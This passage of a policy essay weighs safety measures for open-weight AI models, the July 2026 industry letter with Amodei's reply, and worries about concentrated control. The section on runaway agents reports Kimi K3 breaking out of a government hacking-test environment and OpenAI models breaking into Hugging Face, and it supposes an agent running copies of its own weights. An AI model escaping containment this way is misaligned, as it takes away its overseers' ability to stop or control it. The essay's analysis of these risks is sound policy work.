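| Ethereum's builders and relays | Inference hosts and routers | A refused transaction waits for the next builder, but a refused customer has to look for another host, unless a router does it |
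| The Tornado Cash website | A hub's search page, or an app | A privacy pool gets worse as people leave, and a model doesn't |
| Circle's power to freeze digital dollars | A developer that hasn't published its weights | Nobody has this power once the weights are public |
| Mastodon servers that blocked Gab | Hubs that refuse to list a model | Gab wanted an audience, and a model doesn't need one |

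People who use open models still depend on other companies in some ways. The largest models need about ten expensive processors, and anyone who rents those processors becomes a cloud company's customer. Models also go out of date. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A criminal who couldn't get new releases would fall behind defenders who could.

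Much misuse also has to pass through another company before it harms anyone. If a model on a home computer writes a fraudulent email, the email still has to get past filters such as Gmail's, which apply regardless of what wrote it. Someone who wants to make a virus needs physical materials, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, lists mandatory checks on DNA orders among the defences that help whatever model the attacker used. But a fake nude that a teenager sends to a few classmates may not pass through any such check.

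### Calculating leverage

A rough estimate of safety leverage multiplies three numbers:

leverage = share of harmful use that passes through the layer × share of that use the layer detects and stops × (1 − displacement)

The table applies the formula to a measure at one layer, such as filtering by hosts, with made-up numbers for two kinds of user.

| | Casual misuse | Skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|
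| Share that passes through the layer | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Share detected and stopped | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Displacement | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Leverage | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = about 2% |

Out of 100 casual attempts, 80 reach the layer and the measure blocks 48. Half of those blocked attempts succeed by another route (a displacement of 0.5), so the measure prevents 24. Out of 100 skilled attempts, the measure blocks 18, but 16 of those succeed elsewhere, so it prevents only 2.

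Better detection would do little to stop skilled attackers. A perfect filter would raise leverage from 24 to 40 per cent for casual misuse, but only from about 2 per cent to 3 per cent for skilled attacks. Cutting skilled attackers' displacement from 0.9 to 0.45 would raise leverage to about 10 per cent, even with the current filter. A company that wants to stop skilled users should therefore focus more on where they go next than on its own filter.

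Displacement is also the number researchers know least about. When Parler went offline, its users' overall activity on similar networks did not fall, which suggests displacement of nearly 100 per cent. Use of Tornado Cash fell by about 90 per cent after the sanctions, though some users may have moved to services that nobody counted. A guess of 50 per cent for casual misuse of AI lies between these cases, but the true figure could be far from it.

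Ordinary users may also become harder to stop over time. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with about as much money and computing power as a model developer. They point out that ordinary users don't need to do any difficult work themselves, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone.

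The effects of safety measures at different layers can't just be added together, because a measure at one layer also changes how many people blocked at another succeed by a different route. In the casual case, 24 of the blocked people succeed by another route. If the companies on those routes stopped half of them, the total prevented would rise from 24 to 36 attempts. A host therefore has good reason to keep a filter that looks nearly useless on its own, provided that other companies are likely to adopt one too.

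### One unwilling host

On Ethereum, Tornado Cash transactions still went through, with a short delay, because a few builders accepted them. Hosting works similarly for someone willing to search. Suppose 18 of the 19 hosts of GLM-5 refuse a certain kind of request and one accepts it. A person who tries the hosts in random order, without repeats, needs 10 attempts on average. Someone who gives up after three hosts has only a 3 in 19 chance of success, or 16 per cent.

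The same level of compliance among hosts can therefore stop most people who give up early, but nobody who keeps trying hosts until they find one that doesn't comply. This protection can also fail quickly, because once somebody names a noncompliant host on a forum, everyone who reads the post needs only one attempt.

An unwilling host still depends on suppliers for processors and usually for a way to take payment. A cloud company or card network that cut it off could achieve more than one more host adopting a slightly better filter. This would not work against a host that owns its machines in another country and accepts cryptocurrency, and it makes no difference for a model small enough to run at home.

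### Testing before release

Before release, safety measures need only the developer's cooperation. Testing can show whether a model would give attackers a dangerous new ability, and if it would, the developer can change the model or keep the weights private.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests and gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which checked whether the models would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which checked for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, since anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. These versions were no more capable in dangerous fields than open models already available, so the company concluded that releasing the weights would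 add little risk.

This comparison with existing models is sensible for one release, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable. If every new model is allowed to be 5 per cent more dangerous than the best existing one, ten releases in a row can raise the danger by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). To avoid this, a developer could also compare its model's risk with a fixed limit.

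Few developers report testing this thorough. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten popular language models from 2025 and six image and video models. Of these developers, only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after someone had tampered with it. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but outsiders can't rely on tests they don't know about.

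Governments can test models too. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American study of hacking, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. The results came out on 24 July, three days before Moonshot published the weights, so a government can learn something useful about a foreign model before release. But it can't make a foreign company wait, and tests on a model with its safeguards intact may miss what an attacker could do by altering it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates audits with full access to the model as one of the two most important measures for open weights, because auditors can then try such changes themselves.

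The institute's other top choice is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot tried this for hacking by removing cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. This experiment is important because the best evidence for filtering comes from biology, and a model that can program well may be able to work out much of what Moonshot removed. Moonshot's own description isn't enough to show that the filtering worked.

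### Staged release and gated downloads

A developer can also release a model in stages. Thinking Machines suggests starting with monitored access for a limited group, then opening it to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. A fine-tuning service can come in between, so that people can adapt the model while the company can still see what they do and cut them off. (Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it would benefit if other developers adopted this plan.)

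Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while letting selected security partners use it. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

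Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as a good example, though Z.ai helped write their framework. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws, but many organisations take far longer to install fixes. Defenders already had closed models with similar abilities. If open models normally trail these by four to seven months, waiting two more weeks lengthens the defenders' head start by only about a tenth. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best models for finding and exploiting flaws.

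A more cautious developer could give the weights only to approved users. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* suggests that this may be appropriate for some future models, with stricter conditions for more capable ones. A hub could enforce this restriction by checking identities before each download.

Gating, or restricting downloads to approved users, fails if even one of them leaks the weights. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on 4chan. If each user independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 2 per cent with 20 users and 63 per cent with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Gating can therefore protect a model that a few laboratories need, but probably not one that a thousand companies want to use. It may still be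 worth doing for a while, since a leaked copy is less convenient than a public download and takes time to spread.

### Identity checks, incident reports and recall

After release, developers no longer see most of what people do with their models, so Tse and colleagues look to hubs and hosts to check identities and monitor use. At a host, identity verification makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and logs can reveal an attack split into many harmless-looking requests. Closed-model companies already do both, but there is little public evidence on how well these measures work at hosts of open models, some of which keep no logs. Logs also create a risk for honest customers, because a break-in at the host could expose their requests.

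None of these measures work on a model running on a private machine. Ansari notes that the only fallback would be controls on the processors. Such controls would affect everyone who owns a powerful computer, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

Sharing incident reports could make the checks more effective. If a host closes an account over an attempted attack and warns its competitors, the customer can't just move to another host. Card networks already share information about merchants that banks have dropped. In AI, the EU's code of practice expects developers of the most capable open models to report serious incidents, according to Tse and colleagues. But a developer often won't know about an incident on somebody else's machine, so hosts, hubs and victims would need to report too. They would also need a way to correct mistakes, because a false report could shut a security researcher out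 of every host.

If a model is faulty, its developer may want to recall it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it doesn't control the copies people have downloaded.

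A partial recall can still help. The UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads slows a model's spread, and that a better replacement can make people abandon it sooner. Whether users cooperate depends on the fault. A hospital whose model gives dangerous advice will install the corrected version if told to, but someone who likes a model because it helps with fraud will keep the old one. Recall therefore mainly helps against accidents, and hosts could do much of it by replacing the model for all their customers.

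### Matching measures to threats

The table rates each measure against four kinds of threat. The ratings are judgments, and the evidence behind many of them is thin.

| Measure | Who has to act | Mass consumer abuse | Ordinary cybercrime | Mass-casualty weapons | Runaway AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers, outside testers, governments | Some use | Some use | Very useful if someone can stop the release | Useful |
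| Staged release | Developers | Little use | Gives defenders time | Useful mainly if the weights can stay private | Some use |
| Gated downloads | Developers, hubs | Some use | Little use | Useful with very few recipients | Little use |
| Identity checks and logs | Hosts, fine-tuning services | Very useful | Some use | Some use | Useful for hosted agents |
| Shared incident reports | Hosts, hubs, developers | Some use | Useful | Some use | Useful |
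| Recall | Developers, hubs, hosts | Little use | Little use | Little use | Useful for hosted models |

**Mass consumer abuse.** Fake nudes are the clearest example of a harm that involves many casual users. Most of these users want a finished product, so app stores, payment companies and free browser apps are in a good position to stop them, and a host that runs such an app can filter its pictures. Even imperfect rules at these layers can prevent a lot of abuse. Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are harder to stop this way, because the people who make them have strong reasons to avoid any company that could report them. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making these images.

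Developers of image models could do more before release, such as removing pictures of children and sexual images from the training data, so that a model has less material to combine into sexual images of children. In the same review, the documentation for only two of the six image and video models mentioned filtering data for safety, in one to three sentences each.

**Ordinary cybercrime.** A criminal who sends fraudulent emails or breaks into small businesses usually wants money with little effort. Identity checks at hosts make losing an account a bigger setback, and shared reports make it harder to open the next one. But this kind of crime earns enough to buy a gaming card, and a small model running on one can write convincing emails. The strongest models matter more for hacking, where staged release mainly helps by giving defenders time to find and fix flaws. Axios reports that the security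 company Dream found in August that someone had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Some of the best measures, such as email filters, quick security updates and bank checks on unusual transfers, have nothing to do with AI models. They work against criminals who use any model or none, and switching hosts doesn't get around them.

**Mass-casualty weapons.** A measure against these weapons has to stop nearly every attempt, because a single success could kill a very large number of people. If five groups try independently and a measure has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, it stops all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A leverage of 24 per cent would be a real achievement against fake nudes but almost useless here.

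The most promising measures therefore come before release: filtering the training data, testing what the model can do after tampering, and keeping the weights private if the tests go badly. Checks on DNA orders add a barrier that doesn't depend on the model. Hosts can also help against groups with dangerous intentions but little computing skill. Such a group might use a hosted model, which an expert group would avoid, and the questions it asks over several weeks could reveal its intentions.

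**Runaway AI agents.** An AI agent could also cause harm that nobody asked for. In August, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that, according to an American security firm, Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government environment for hacking tests. Closed models have done similar things, such as when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse.

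Openness probably affects what people can do after an agent escapes. If a closed model starts behaving dangerously, its developer can stop it everywhere at once. With an open model, each host has to shut it down separately, and an agent with a copy of its own weights and a machine to run them on would not need a host. Fast incident reports matter more than filters when an agent escapes, because the customer running it may want it stopped too and would then have no reason to move to another host, as a criminal might.

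### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

These measures give considerable power to developers, hosts and other companies. Whether they should have it became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the launch of Kimi K3 had unsettled Silicon Valley and the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models.

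On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter against such restrictions. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the original 25 signatories, including Hugging Face, Meta and Microsoft. By early August there were 235 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes companies at almost every layer of the chain, among them hosts such as Fireworks and Together, the makers of Ollama and LM Studio, and closed-model developers such as OpenAI and Google.

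The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can reliably trace or reverse modified versions. It argues that closed models aren't safe by default either, because they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. It also argues that open weights let many more people find flaws and build safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The letter asks the government to fund computing for researchers, avoid "premature restrictions", and base protections on harms that have occurred. It doesn't commit the signatories to any safety measures.

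Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, replied on 27 July in a post on the website of Anthropic. Amodei denied that the company had ever wanted a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, Amodei wrote, but it would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei instead supported three measures:

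- tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China
- action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei agreed that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but not that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The main example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Amodei wanted tests before release to settle such questions, and accepted that the tests would have to be global, with China taking part.

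The two sides disagree mainly about when to act, and less about bans than the headlines suggested. The letter favors rules that respond to demonstrated harm, which is reasonable if society can correct a mistake afterwards. Published weights can't be recalled, so Amodei's position is stronger for a model that might help kill thousands of people. Waiting for evidence risks much less harm if a model's worst likely use is writing spam, and mandatory testing could burden a small developer for little benefit. Amodei would exempt less capable models for this reason, but it is hard to decide who should set the threshold.

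In Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia said that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems" and that everyone who deploys advanced AI has to manage them. This is a fair answer to the idea that openness is the main problem. The models that broke into Hugging Face that month were closed, and an open one helped investigate. The incident shows that closed models need testing too, but not that open and closed models are equally easy to control after something goes wrong.

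Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from more restrictions on open ones and from tighter chip controls, which would slow its Chinese competitors. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or fine-tuning for open models. We can't tell from these interests which claims are false, but they are a reason to check both sides' claims carefully.

### Does openness spread power?

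David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, that publishing a model does not by itself take power away from large companies, though the letter assumes it does. Other people can reuse and adapt the model, but the data, computing, skilled labour and software needed to build a competitive one remain in few hands. Large companies can also benefit from outsiders' work on their open models, and use the language of openness to argue against regulation.

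Newer evidence supports much of this. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) states that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and cites research finding that closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. It also describes how internet companies championed openness while growing, then made their own systems more closed. Lee and colleagues, including Widder, criticise American federal documents for treating openness as a property of the model alone. A model is useful only with the hubs, file formats and runtimes around it, and these can create dependence even when the weights are free.

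Supporters of open weights can answer that a concentrated market is better when customers can change hosts and keep the same model. A customer of a closed model that wants to leave has to switch models and may have to rebuild its product. Brookings warned in a later commentary defending open models that relying on a handful of closed developers would increase the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep competitors out.

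Both arguments can be right, so safety policy faces an awkward choice. The dependence that worries Widder, Whittaker and West also enables some of these companies to stop misuse. If public money paid for ten good alternatives to Hugging Face, the market would be healthier, but a model that one hub removed would be easier to find on another. Safety rules can also make the market more concentrated, because a large host can afford lawyers, identity checks and a monitoring team, while a small one may have to close or sell.

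### The fear of misuse by those in control

A company that can block a dangerous model can also block a competitor's model or one that a government dislikes. Similar things have already happened. Bluesky hid accounts under pressure from Turkey. Stripe dropped a legal wishlist site for sex workers while serving Civitai. An Illinois sheriff pressed the card networks to cut off a website that the sheriff had no legal power to close. Because of the White House's June 2026 order, every customer temporarily lost access to two Anthropic models.

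It can be hard to tell a safety measure from a political or commercial one, because the same rule may serve both purposes. China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. The ban could keep dangerous tools from criminals and also reserve useful ones for China. Z.ai's licence requires a security review of very large hosts, but gives Z.ai a lot of freedom to decide what the review involves.

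People who want companies to act can reply that these companies already decide what to carry, often in private and without giving reasons. A law could make that power more accountable by defining the prohibited conduct, requiring companies to explain removals, and giving the affected person a quick appeal to someone outside the company. Regular tests of hosts' filters could include harmless requests to show whether the filters block too much. The companies could publish how many requests and models they refused, and how many of those decisions came from a government.

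These protections have drawbacks. Publishing a filter's exact rules helps people get round it, and an appeal before removal would give everyone time to copy the model, as Civitai's advance notice did. In urgent cases, a company could remove the model first and hear the appeal within days. Narrow rules are also easier to evade than broad ones, since a developer can rename a cyberattack model as a security assistant. But a broad power to remove anything "unsafe" would depend entirely on the judgment of whoever held it, and Hugging Face may soon have a new owner.
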